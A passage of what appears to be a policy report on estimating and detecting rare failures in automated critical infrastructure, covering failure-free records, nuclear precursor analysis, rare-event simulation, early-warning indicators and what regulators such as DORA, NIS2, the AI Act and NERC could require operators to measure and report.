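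The method can also use some of the evidence from old software to assess an update. Suppose a car's old software has driven those 69 million miles without a death. Assessors need another 19 million miles without a death if they are 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, but about 170 million if they are only 80% confident. The larger figure is more than the old version needed because the assessors have no separate reason to trust the new design.

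A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point, because assessors eventually become more willing to believe that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is worse. In a related example, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculated that 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in winter counted as only about 120 in summer, even though the software stayed the same and summer was probably safer.

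These results depend heavily on θ, which a company has an obvious reason to overstate. No amount of failure-free operation can support a claim stricter than ε. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add that an assumption that is cautious for one claim may be optimistic for another. For example, an assessor who wants to estimate the chance that a system will survive the next ten years has to work out a new worst case.

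### Learning from near misses in nuclear plants

Reactor-core damage is so rare that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studies events that could have led to it. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme reviews reports of equipment failures and shutdowns, and uses a model of the plant to calculate how close each event came to damaging the core.

Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the grid while one of its two emergency generators is broken. If the other generator has a 2% chance of failing, and staff then have a 5% chance of failing to restore power in time, the probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. Ten such events in 1,000 reactor-years would suggest a risk of about one damaged core per 100,000 reactor-years, even though no core was damaged.

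The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) states that the agency screened 165 event reports in 2024, analysed 24 of them and found nine precursors, plus a tenth through an inspection. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 were the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

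Hunter takes the absence of any significant upward trend as a sign that the industry manages its risks effectively. This evidence seems thin to us, because two serious precursors in ten years are far too few to reveal a moderate change. There were also 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in the past three years, which ties the record for any three-year period.

This approach would suit cloud services and power grids, where automation produces many near misses. A cloud company could estimate, for each automatic failover, the chance that the remaining servers would also have failed. But the estimate depends on the model, and any route to disaster that the model omits gets a probability of zero. The NRC has had decades to refine its models, whereas a cloud service may change every day, which would make its model harder to keep accurate.

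### Simulating rare failures

Engineers can also create failures in a simulator, but in ordinary simulation most runs produce no failure. If a disaster has a probability of one in a million, estimating that probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million runs. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) reviews methods that steer the simulator towards failure and then correct the estimate for that steering.

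One of these, *importance sampling*, makes faults artificially common. If a breaker really fails once in 1,000 attempts, the simulator might make it fail once in 10 and count each resulting blackout as a hundredth of one. According to *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007), a poor choice of which faults to make more common can produce a much worse estimate than ordinary simulation would.

*Splitting* leaves the fault rates alone and breaks the path to disaster into stages. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies it to the controller of a self-driving car:

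1. Run many simulations and measure how close each one comes to a violation.
2. Discard the runs that don't come close enough to pass the first threshold.
3. Replace them with copies of the runs that did, and simulate each copy afresh from the point where it passed.
4. Repeat with stricter thresholds until some runs end in a violation, then multiply the proportions that passed each stage.

If one run in ten passes each stage and there are six stages, the estimated probability of passing all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, about 32,000 runs give the same precision as 100 million ordinary runs.

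The engineer still has to define what "closer to failure" means, which *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) calls a well-known difficulty. For example, a grid simulation that measured closeness by the number of disconnected lines might have missed the Iberian blackout, where high voltage spread the failure. Steering also can't find a mechanism that the simulator lacks. Before July 2024, a model of northern Virginia's grid without the data centres' dip counters could not have shown the grid losing 1,500 MW the way it did that month, however long the model ran.

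### Can operators pool their records?

If thirty companies are similar and their failures are independent, ten years without a failure at each gives 300 system-years, enough to show a failure rate below one in a hundred years. Even making sure the companies' records are comparable takes care. Hadley and colleagues note that banks that add other banks' losses to their own have to filter out losses that don't fit their size and business. They may also have to apply the higher of two reporting thresholds, which excludes some of their own smaller losses.

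Shared causes are a bigger problem, as the earlier calculation about two payment suppliers showed. Suppose all 30 companies use the same control software. Let a be the yearly rate of local disasters at each company, and b the rate of shared disasters that hit all 30 at once. The probability that all of them have a clean decade is:

e^(−(300a + 10b))

Setting this to 5% gives 300a + 10b ≈ 3. If there are no shared disasters, a can be at most 0.01 a year, as the companies hoped. But if there are no local disasters, b can be as high as 0.3 a year, the same bound one company would get from its own record. The other 29 records don't tighten the bound on shared disasters, which would do the most harm.

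Systems that run the same software can still fail separately. The record contains 300 system-years of evidence about defects that depend on local conditions, such as an unusual mix of equipment, but only ten years of evidence about defects that a particular date or a central update would trigger everywhere. If the supplier replaced the software two years ago, the record contains only two years of evidence about shared failures in the new version, so the bound on b rises to 1.5 a year.

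## Which warning signs can be seen before a failure?

Failure records from even 30 companies give only a loose upper limit on the risk of a disaster that hits all of them at once. Operators can learn more from measurements that change before a disaster, if whatever causes the disaster leaves a trace that someone can see.

| Mechanism | Indicator | Who holds the data | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
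| Automation uses up reserves | Spare capacity in the worst hours of the year | Grid operator or cloud company | Strong, because it measures the margin directly |
| Standby equipment fails unnoticed | Time without a backup that has passed a realistic test | The equipment's owner | Strong, for the same reason |
| Retries and restarts hide a fault | Retries and repeated repairs per million requests | Cloud company | Moderate: simulations and incident reports |
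| Operators lose practice | Share of unannounced drills finished in time | The operators' employer | Moderate for pilots, weak for grid and cloud staff |
| Many sites' protective equipment reacts together | Demand that leaves the grid after a voltage dip | Grid operator has the total, each site has its own settings | Strong, but mostly from one region |
| Forecasts share errors | Correlation between models' errors on extreme days | Anyone who archives the forecasts | Moderate: good experiments, few extreme days |
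| Market makers withdraw together | Market depth on tense days | Exchanges and regulators | Moderate: one well-studied crash |
| Suppliers share a dependency | Overlap among the suppliers' own suppliers | Scattered among many companies | Strong that the risk exists, weak that a map would reveal it |
| A grid nears a tipping point | Variance and autocorrelation of voltage and current | Grid operator | Moderate in simulations, weak on real grids |
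| A software defect needs rare timing | Near misses in timing | The software's owner, if it logs them | Weak |

### Reading the simple indicators

Most of these indicators show how much margin is left but not when a failure will happen. For example, a grid with almost no reserve capacity can still get through a mild winter without failing.

A grid's spare capacity in its worst hours is more useful to track than its yearly average, which might be 3,000 MW even if only 200 MW is spare on one cold evening. Retries should be measured as a share of requests. If a service goes from 10,000 retries on a million requests to 15,000 on two million, the rate falls from 1% to 0.75% even though the count rises by half.

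Drills are an unreliable way to detect fading skills because companies hold so few of them. Suppose a company runs ten a year and investigates if operators fail three or more. If the operators' true success rate is still 90%, they will fail that many by chance in 7% of years. If it has fallen to 70%, the company will miss the decline in 38% of years.

Market depth is easy to measure, but it can vanish too fast to give a useful warning. In the flash crash of 2010, most buy orders disappeared within minutes. The size of the drops in depth on earlier days of market stress is a better guide to what might happen on the next one.

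### Critical slowing down

Some researchers have looked for signals that a collapse is approaching. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances when they are near a tipping point, an effect called *critical slowing down*.

Let x be the distance between a grid's voltage and its usual level, and a the share of a disturbance that remains at the next measurement:

x(next) = a·x(now) + new disturbance

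After five measurements, 3% of a disturbance is left if a is 0.5, and 59% if a is 0.9. As a increases, each measurement resembles the previous one more closely, so the *autocorrelation*, which is the correlation between successive measurements, rises. In this simple model, the autocorrelation equals a.

The variance rises too, because old disturbances pile up on new ones. If the new disturbances have variance s², the total variance V must satisfy V = a²V + s², which gives:

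V = s²/(1 − a²)

When a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, V roughly quadruples, even though the disturbances are no larger. An analyst can look for both increases without a model of the grid.

Rising variance tends to be a late warning sign. For a common type of tipping point that includes voltage collapse, theory predicts that variance grows as 1/√d, where d is the remaining distance to the tipping point, so it only doubles while the system covers the first three-quarters of that distance.

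A computer service takes longer to recover from a surge as its normal load approaches its capacity. A server that can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30 will clear a backlog of 100 in 20 steps. If it receives 34 per step, it needs 100 steps. Engineers could therefore detect shrinking spare capacity by timing how long a service takes to recover from small surges, although this arithmetic leaves out retries.

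### Tests on power grids

Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012), in *Predicting Critical Transitions from Time Series Synchrophasor Data*, simulated a small grid with three generators and raised demand by 21–27% a minute until the grid became unstable. They used 100 runs to build a formula that estimates the time left before instability from variance, autocorrelation and the trends in both. The estimates were good in 20 further runs, especially close to instability.

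They also tested the formula on scanned paper charts of the grid's frequency from the blackout of 10 August 1996, which cut off 7.5 million customers in western North America. The formula would have predicted the blackout three minutes before the grid broke apart. That might be enough time for an automatic response, but it gives a person very little time to act.

All the simulated runs ended in instability, so no warning in the experiment could have been a false alarm. The researchers note that a real control room would first have to record both measures under normal conditions.

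*Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013) found that small simulated grids recovered more slowly from disturbances as they neared failure, but autocorrelation rose early enough to be a useful warning in only a few measurements. The variance of voltage near customers was a more useful sign.

*Identifying Useful Statistical Indicators of Proximity to Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (Ghanavati, Hines and Lakoba, 2014) used a larger model based on New England's grid. At some places near customers, voltage variance rose noticeably when demand was still 10–15% below the tipping point. Adding measurement noise of 1% hid most of the useful signals, and filtering restored some. Near generators, voltage variance remained useless even after filtering, largely because automatic controls hold the voltage steady there, but the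 autocorrelation of currents still gave a warning.

Another of their experiments comes close to masking. They disconnected a capacitor, which lowered the voltage and cut the grid's margin of stability. A transformer then adjusted automatically and brought the voltage almost back to normal, so the problem no longer showed in the average voltage. But currents on several nearby lines fluctuated more than before. These fluctuations were only a partial guide to the problem's location, since some other nearby lines showed no increase.

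### How many false alarms?

The best-known error rates come from ecology and climate research. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, fitted a stable model and a model approaching a tipping point to each of three data sets. They simulated each model 500 times and checked whether a trend in variance could distinguish the two. They compared this method with a *likelihood test*, which determines which model fits the data better.

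| Data | Collapses caught at 5% false alarms: variance | Likelihood test | False alarms when catching 90% of collapses: variance | Likelihood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice-core record of a glaciation | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Variance was practically worthless in two of the three cases, because an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time would also catch 5% of collapses. The test conditions were also favourable, since the simulated systems had the kind of tipping point that both methods are designed to detect.

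When failures are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. Suppose a system collapses on one day in 1,000, and an alarm catches 25% of collapses but also goes off on 5% of other days. Operators would get about 200 false alarms for each correct one. Grids collapse far less often than that, so the same alarm would give them even more false alarms for each correct one.

Variance can also rise because the disturbances get bigger, for instance as a grid adds wind and solar power. To avoid false alarms in such cases, the method in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) raises an alarm only if variance accelerates in the way theory predicts near a tipping point. It detected all 100 approaching collapses in one simulated system and gave few false alarms overall, but its estimates of when the collapse would come were rough.

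A recent field test shows how hard it is to apply simulation results to real data. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) studied temperature records from honeybee colonies. They found the expected trends, but often in colonies that survived too. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better predictor, but still a modest one. Anyone proposing a sophisticated indicator for a power grid should likewise check that it beats a simple one, such as the amount of reserve left.

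### The problem with studying past collapses

Another reason the 1996 blackout is weak evidence is that researchers chose it because it ended in a collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, tested how much this kind of selection matters by simulating populations in a constant environment, with no approaching tipping point, and picking out 266 that had died out by chance. Many of these showed stronger upward trends in variance and autocorrelation than the full set of simulations.

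This happens because a population that dies out by chance must first have a run of bad luck. During that run, each measurement is close to the one before and far from the average, which looks like critical slowing down. The populations were still likely to recover when the supposed warning appeared.

IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2020) describes four measures of stress on a grid. When applied to conditions just before a major blackout, they showed high stress in the places where the failure later spread. This is promising, but operators also need to know how often the measures are high on days when nothing happens. They could find out by running the measures on several years of ordinary data.

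### Failures that come without slowing

In their work on error rates, Boettiger and Hastings list three kinds of collapse that happen without a gradual drift towards a tipping point: an outside shock, a chance fluctuation and a change too rapid to leave a trend. Conversely, *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) points out that some systems slow down without any abrupt shift.

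Many infrastructure failures belong to these three kinds. The oversized file that crashed Cloudflare's network was a sudden change, and the line faults in Virginia were outside shocks. Markets may not fit the theory either. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) cites research that found no critical slowing down before financial meltdowns, although variability sometimes rose.

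The Iberian blackout had visible warning signs. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) describes power swings from 12:03 to 12:07 and from 12:19 to 12:21, the second about 12 minutes before the collapse. But according to *Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026), rising voltage caused the blackout, not the swings. A visible warning sign can therefore direct attention to the wrong danger.

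### A smaller event before a larger one

Sometimes the best warning is a smaller version of the same failure. Data centres in northern Virginia twice dropped about 1,500 MW of demand before they dropped 3,800 MW in July 2026. Based on the figures in Wharton's slides, the July event removed about 22% of the demand in Dominion's area within a minute or two.

The earlier losses were valuable because they revealed that equipment at many sites reacted to the same dips. Engineers could then ask how much demand had similar settings, and from that figure they could have foreseen a much larger loss. The size of the earlier losses was a poor guide, since extrapolating from it would have predicted another 1,500 MW.

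As far as Amazon's account shows, the timing defect behind its October 2025 outage produced no warning signs. Traffic, error rates and spare capacity could all have been normal until one program ran unusually slowly and applied an outdated plan. A log of near misses might have helped. Suppose a clean-up routine deletes plans more than an hour old, and applying a plan normally takes a minute. Engineers would probably have recorded a 50-minute run as a near miss only if they already suspected that slow runs were dangerous, and then they could have fixed the defect.

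### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator usually becomes less reliable once people's pay or reputation depends on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A company that fails two drills in ten can replace the two hardest with easy ones and report a perfect score. Trading firms can make a market look deep with orders they intend to cancel.

Even a statistical measure can improve while the system gets worse. Suppose the errors of two forecasts each have variance σ² and their correlation is 0.9. If each supplier adds independent random noise, also with variance σ², the correlation drops to 0.45, so the forecasts look more independent. But the error variance of their average rises from 0.95σ² to 1.45σ². A regulator that tracked only the correlation would see an improvement, so it needs to track accuracy as well.

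This can happen without anyone cheating. As Albustami and Taha point out, the steps that calmed Spain's power swings could also reduce the margin against overvoltage. An automated controller set to minimise swings could reduce that margin in the same way, but much faster, unless its instructions also include a voltage limit.

Some indicators are harder to manipulate than others. A company would find it difficult to fake a test in which an outsider picks the day and disconnects the main system. It could much more easily improve a figure that it calculates from its own logs, using its own definition of a repair, without improving the system itself.

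### From the most to the least observable

Ranked by how early and how clearly someone could see them coming, the mechanisms fall roughly in this order:

1. **Shrinking reserves.** An operator can measure them at any time, long before they are needed.
2. **Dead backups.** A realistic test finds them, but nothing else may.
3. **Retries and repeated repairs.** Software can count them continuously, though an overload may follow within minutes of a rise.
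4. **Sites that react together.** One small event can expose the pattern. Before that, someone has to collect settings from many owners.
5. **Fading skills.** Drills reveal large declines, but not how people would handle a fault that nobody has thought of.
6. **Vanishing market depth.** The data are plentiful, but calm days reveal little and a crash may leave no time to act.
7. **Shared forecast errors.** These may appear only in extreme weather, which is rare.
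8. **A grid near a tipping point.** Sensors already collect the data, but nobody has shown that the alarms would be reliable on a real grid.
9. **Shared suppliers.** The evidence exists, but no single company holds enough of it.
10. **Timing defects.** They may leave no trace at all until the day they cause a failure.

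## What could regulators require operators to measure and report?

Operators' logs already contain many of the figures that would reveal a shrinking safety margin, and regulators could ask for them. Existing rules mostly require operators to manage risks, list suppliers and report serious incidents, so regulators rarely learn of faults that automation corrects before customers notice.

### Rules for banks and their suppliers

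The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, exchanges and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for digital services, including the main subcontractors behind any service that supports a critical function. Supervisors can combine the registers to find a supplier that many firms share, even if none of the firms knows that the others depend on it. In November 2025 they designated 19 critical providers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which they now oversee directly.

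DORA requires firms to report major incidents. Several smaller incidents count as one major incident if they have the same apparent cause, happen at least twice in six months and would together be major. This rule could expose a fault that a firm keeps patching, but only if the fault harms the service. DORA also requires backup systems and enough capacity for peak demand, but firms don't have to report regularly how much capacity is left.

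The UK has a similar regime for critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Once the Treasury designates a supplier, the supplier must map the resources behind its services, test how it would cope with severe disruption and rehearse an incident with some of its customers. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later they did not yet bind any company because the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

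### Rules for other European infrastructure

The EU's NIS2 directive covers energy, transport, water, health, cloud services and several other sectors. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission was still pursuing 19 of the 27 for failing to do so fully. Operators must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. NIS2 defines near misses, but operators can choose whether to report them.

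As introduced in November 2025, the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend similar duties to data centres and companies that manage other firms' computers. Regulators could designate critical suppliers, and operators would have to report some incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. The bill leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws written specifically for AI. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, the Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a "safety component" in running road traffic, digital infrastructure or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Fully automated operation remains legal, but people must be able to oversee the system, and where relevant it must have built-in limits that it can't override. The Act also requires automatic logs, and a report within two days if an AI system causes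 serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027.

Even then, they may not cover much of the automation that matters here. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect people or equipment but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud data centres. A forecast used to set a grid's reserves, or an AI agent that restarts programs, could fall outside this description.

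### North American grids

NERC's mandatory standards come closer to measuring margins. Grid operators must prepare to hold enough reserve to replace their largest single loss of supply. Once a year, they must also test their plan for losing their main control room. They record how long the switch to the backup takes, which must be no more than two hours, and then run the backup for at least two hours. But the backup may use the same software as the main control room, so the test doesn't show whether staff could manage without that software.

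The standards are weaker on large customers that suddenly disconnect from the grid. NERC's board acknowledged in a resolution (NERC, 2026) that existing methods had not predicted the many losses of computing load since 2022. The equipment involved is mostly conventional, although AI is driving much of the growth in demand.

NERC issued a Level 3 alert about these loads on 4 May 2026. This is its highest level of alert, according to Mitchell, in *NERC to Host FAQ Webinar on Level 3 Computational Load Alert Requirements*. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) sets out seven "essential actions" for grid companies. Among other things, they should:

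- collect the settings of each data centre's backup power and protective equipment, including when it would reconnect;
- work out how much load an area can take before voltage or frequency becomes unstable;
- identify single faults that could make many data centres leave at once;
- install recorders that show how each site behaves during a disturbance.

Grid companies had to report their progress on the actions by 3 August, but the actions were voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring them.

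One test the alert recommends is raising and lowering the voltage at a new site by at least 10% where possible. This would probably miss the problem in Virginia, because voltage fell to 25–40% of normal during the July 2024 event. A site could pass the test and still disconnect in a real fault, so engineers would learn more from the equipment settings.

In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards by 31 December 2026 because it wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could offer. The draft standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. NERC can't enforce its standards until FERC approves them.

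The standards would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). In May, NERC had been considering thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kV. The difference could be important because the roughly 60 connections that lost 1,500 MW in July 2024 lost an average of only 25 MW each. Some may have belonged to larger sites, so the 50 MW threshold might still cover much of that load, but FERC should find out how much it would exclude.

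Ride-through may take longer. Slides published by ERCOT (2026) show that in May the drafting team expected to leave it for a second phase or later, but by August NERC (2026) was calling it a high priority. FERC has asked for a plan for the next set of standards by 1 March 2027.

### New York's inventory of AI

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to disclose how they use AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that they must list every use of AI in their operations and submit their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with common frameworks for governing AI. They must also state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first filings were due within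 60 days, and reports will follow twice a year.

The commission was worried about growing dependence on systems that can invent facts, be misconfigured or attacked, or fail in unfamiliar conditions. Its chairman, Rory Christian, said AI had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools also carry risks.

The utilities' public replies were cooperative but brief. National Grid said it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and regulation. Con Edison said it used AI to improve customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find equipment problems before they affect customers.

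An inventory of AI uses is a sensible start, because a regulator can't ask about a system it doesn't know about. But an inventory doesn't measure how much a utility depends on each system. National Grid, for example, uses a system called GridCARE to free up grid capacity for large customers. The inventory should show that the system exists, but not necessarily how much margin is left after those customers connect.

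The order defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. If utilities read the definition narrowly, they could leave out conventional fixed-rule automation, which caused most of the outages described earlier.

### What the rules leave out

| Rules | Spare capacity | Absorbed faults | Takeover drills | Shared dependencies | Tail estimates |
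|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Required, but no regular report | Only repeated incidents that add up to a major one | Yearly continuity tests | Yes, through the registers | No |
| UK critical third parties | No figure required | No | Incident rehearsals | Yes, mapped by each supplier | Severe scenarios without probabilities |
| NIS2 | No | Voluntary reports of near misses | No timed drill | Partly, through checks on suppliers | No |
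| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No | Some incidents that could have done harm | No timed drill | Partly, through designated suppliers | No |
| AI Act | No | Possibly in logs | Human oversight, but no timed drill | No | No |
| NERC's existing standards | Yes, for the largest loss of supply | No | Yes, for backup control rooms | Partly, in planning studies | No |
| NERC's 2026 alert | Yes, as room for more load | Recordings of disturbances | No | Yes, for sites that react to one fault | Studies of credible faults without probabilities |
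| New York's order | No | No | No | Not directly | No |

Operators' reports most often leave out estimates of the risk of rare disasters and records of faults that the system absorbed before they disrupted service. The fault records would be easier to add. Estimates of rare disasters are so uncertain that a company could get almost any answer by choosing its assumptions, so regulators would learn more from the underlying data.

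### Confidential reports of absorbed faults

Each quarter, an operator could report how many faults its automation corrected, sorted by cause, and the lowest level its spare capacity reached. The fault counts should include corrections made by conventional software as well as AI.

Operators would need to file a fuller report only in unusual cases. A regulator might ask for one when automation applies the same fix to the same fault more than ten times in 30 days, or when a correction leaves less than a quarter of the normal margin. The payment program that an agent restarted every other day would cross the first threshold, with 15 restarts in 30 days.

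Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports them promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. An infrastructure scheme could likewise send reports to a body that doesn't issue fines.

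Software can produce the counts with little effort once a company has set it up. If an operator also had to write 20 fuller reports a year and each took a day, they would take one engineer about a month.

The main objection to comparing fault counts is that companies count faults differently. One may record 64 retries as 64 faults and another may record them as one, so a ranking would mostly favor companies whose definitions produce lower counts. Regulators could instead compare each company with its own past figures and require it to recalculate them whenever it changes a definition.

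### Minimum reserves for extreme errors

EU rules already require grid operators to hold enough reserve to cover the largest single equipment loss and at least 99% of past imbalances. The other 1% is about 88 hours a year, which could easily include an extreme forecast error.

The stricter minimum described earlier also covers the worst forecast error the grid must survive. To apply it, operators would need to keep records of their hourly forecast errors for as long as possible and test each new model on old storms that were not in its training data. Under this minimum, the operator in the earlier storm example would have to find another 450 MW.

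Whether the extra reserve is worth its cost depends on when the operator holds it. Suppose it costs $5 per MW per hour and that, without it, a storm like this one would leave customers 450 MW short for five hours once a decade. If each undelivered megawatt-hour does $10,000 of harm, the shortfall costs $22.5 million, or an average of $2.25 million a year.

| When the operator holds the extra 450 MW | Cost a year | Average harm avoided a year |
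|---|---|---|
| All year | $19.7 million | $2.25 million |
| Only in the 500 stormiest hours | $1.1 million | $2.25 million |

Holding the reserve all year would be poor value unless the shortage set off a wider blackout costing at least $197 million. Holding it only for storms is worth about twice its cost, provided forecasters recognise the dangerous hours in advance.

The choice of extreme error is the most contentious part, because customers pay for caution while the operator takes the blame for a blackout. A regulator could publish the size and estimated frequency of the error it chose, so that people could debate it openly.

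### Timed operation without AI

A regulator could require operators to switch off an AI system and show that they can keep the service running without it. The operators would report how long they took to regain stable control, how many errors they made and what share of the staff had taken part in such a drill.

One proposal is that institutions should be able to run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice. The most detailed version, for chemical plants, requires staff to know which warning signs mean they must switch the AI off and who has the authority to do so. They might then have 30 minutes to bring the plant to a stable state. The AI is switched back on only after an investigation, and at first it is limited to giving advice.

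A 72-hour test can reveal problems that a two-hour drill would miss. It spans nine eight-hour shifts, so a company can't rely on its single best crew, and it lasts long enough for old forecasts and saved data to expire. A large operator can afford the extra labour: ten additional people on every shift would work 720 hours in total, which costs $72,000 at $100 an hour. Less efficient operation during the test could cost much more.

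The strongest objection to the test is that it could cause an outage. To reduce that risk, operators could start in a simulator, then test one site or region in mild conditions. The AI could keep running in the background with its advice hidden, so that the advice could be restored if staff got into trouble.

Running without AI also shouldn't require operators to do everything by hand. Nobody could manually update the address records behind Amazon's database, but simpler software could take over from an AI agent. Emergency protection should stay on throughout.

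Long tests are too rare to give a reliable success rate. An operator that passes one a year for ten years could still have about a one in four chance of failing each test. Frequent short drills would better measure how well staff can take over from the AI, and an occasional long test would show what runs down over time.

### Limits on automated actions

Regulators could require operators to list what each program is allowed to change and the most equipment it can remove in one action, and to record every time a program reaches its limit. They might also require a person's approval before automation removes more equipment than the service can currently spare or changes settings for more than 1% of customers at once.

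Sharma and Pursiainen suggest matching oversight to the task. AI could act alone when people would be too slow, as in balancing a grid within milliseconds. In steady operation, it could act under supervision. A person would have to approve high-consequence decisions such as restoring service or reconfiguring the system. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits.

AI agents are useful in the cloud largely because they restore service quickly, so the rule on restoring service would remove much of their benefit. It seems better to require permission only for actions above a certain size. An agent could then restart one faulty program by itself but would need permission to move a whole region's traffic.

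Requiring approval for some repairs could add little delay. If an agent makes 1,000 repairs a year, 2% of them need approval and each approval takes ten minutes, the total delay is 200 minutes a year. In February 2026, Cloudflare mistakenly withdrew customers' IP addresses, which disrupted service for six hours. Preventing one disruption of that length every 21 months would make up for the delays if both affected the same number of customers.

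Reviewers who have approved 99 harmless requests may not read the hundredth carefully. In a large outage, dozens of requests could also arrive at once, when reviewers have the least time to consider them. Regulators could include deliberately harmful requests in drills and measure how many the reviewers reject.

### Joint scenario tests

Emergency plans that are reasonable for each company can fail when all the companies use them at once. Suppose ten companies rent servers in the same cloud region, and each plans to move to 1,000 servers in a second region if the first fails. If the second region has 4,000 spare servers, any one company's plan would work, but all ten together would be 6,000 servers short.

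A joint test would reveal whether companies' combined plans would exhaust a backup they share. Each company tells the regulator what it would do, including how many servers it would request, how soon, and from whom. The regulator adds up the plans, and the companies then respond to the combined result. The test would count as a failure if any backup that two or more companies rely on ran short.

The Bank of England ran a similar exercise in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other financial firms. It asked how they would respond to a severe market shock, combined their responses and asked them to respond again. Some funds expected to borrow more from banks than the banks were willing to lend, which neither side could have discovered from its own plan.

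Joint tests take a lot of staff time, so a regulator might run one every two or three years and include only the largest firms and suppliers. Companies may also object to revealing their plans to competitors, but the regulator can keep individual answers secret and tell each company only which of its assumptions failed. A joint test also covers only the scenarios that someone thought to include.

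### The case against new duties

Reporting requirements already overlap. After a serious cloud failure at a European bank, different companies could have to file separate reports under DORA and NIS2, and later the AI Act, with different deadlines. The European Commission proposed a single reporting portal in November 2025 to reduce this duplication. New requirements would also cost small operators the most per customer. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, that is 25 cents per customer for a utility with two million customers and $25 for one with 20,000.

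A regulator's database of weak points would help attackers, as would a complete dependency map. To reduce this risk, regulators could collect counts and margins centrally but leave detailed network maps with the companies, where inspectors can examine them. NERC already gives FERC an anonymised summary of the responses to its alerts. But a summary that hides companies' names may also hide a supplier they share.

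Rules can also produce paperwork without making anything safer. A company can state that its staff will switch to manual control without ever checking whether they can. A requirement to submit the results of unannounced tests is harder to satisfy with a well-written policy, so regulators have good reason to prefer tests to inventories once they know which systems matter.

Finally, rules can delay automation that does more good than harm. Energinet's new method of setting reserves saves an estimated 50 million kroner a year, so waiting a year for approval would cost Danish customers about that much. Google's repair model would have taken longer to return broken servers to service if every diagnosis had needed a regulator's approval. Most of the measures above avoid this problem because they let operators introduce a system before reporting on it.

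Clear rules may even help developers, who would know what to build. Cooper (2026) argues in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that firm standards need not slow the market, since the first data centres built to Texas's new rules are about to open. Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells energy-storage systems, and so has a commercial interest in such rules. We also can't tell from a few early projects how many others the rules discouraged.

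Regulators could limit the reporting burden by starting with the operators whose failure would affect the most people and asking for only two or three figures. They could stop collecting any figure that hasn't affected a decision after three years, unless it concerns a rare danger. The reserve available in a severe storm, for example, may not affect any decision until such a storm arrives.
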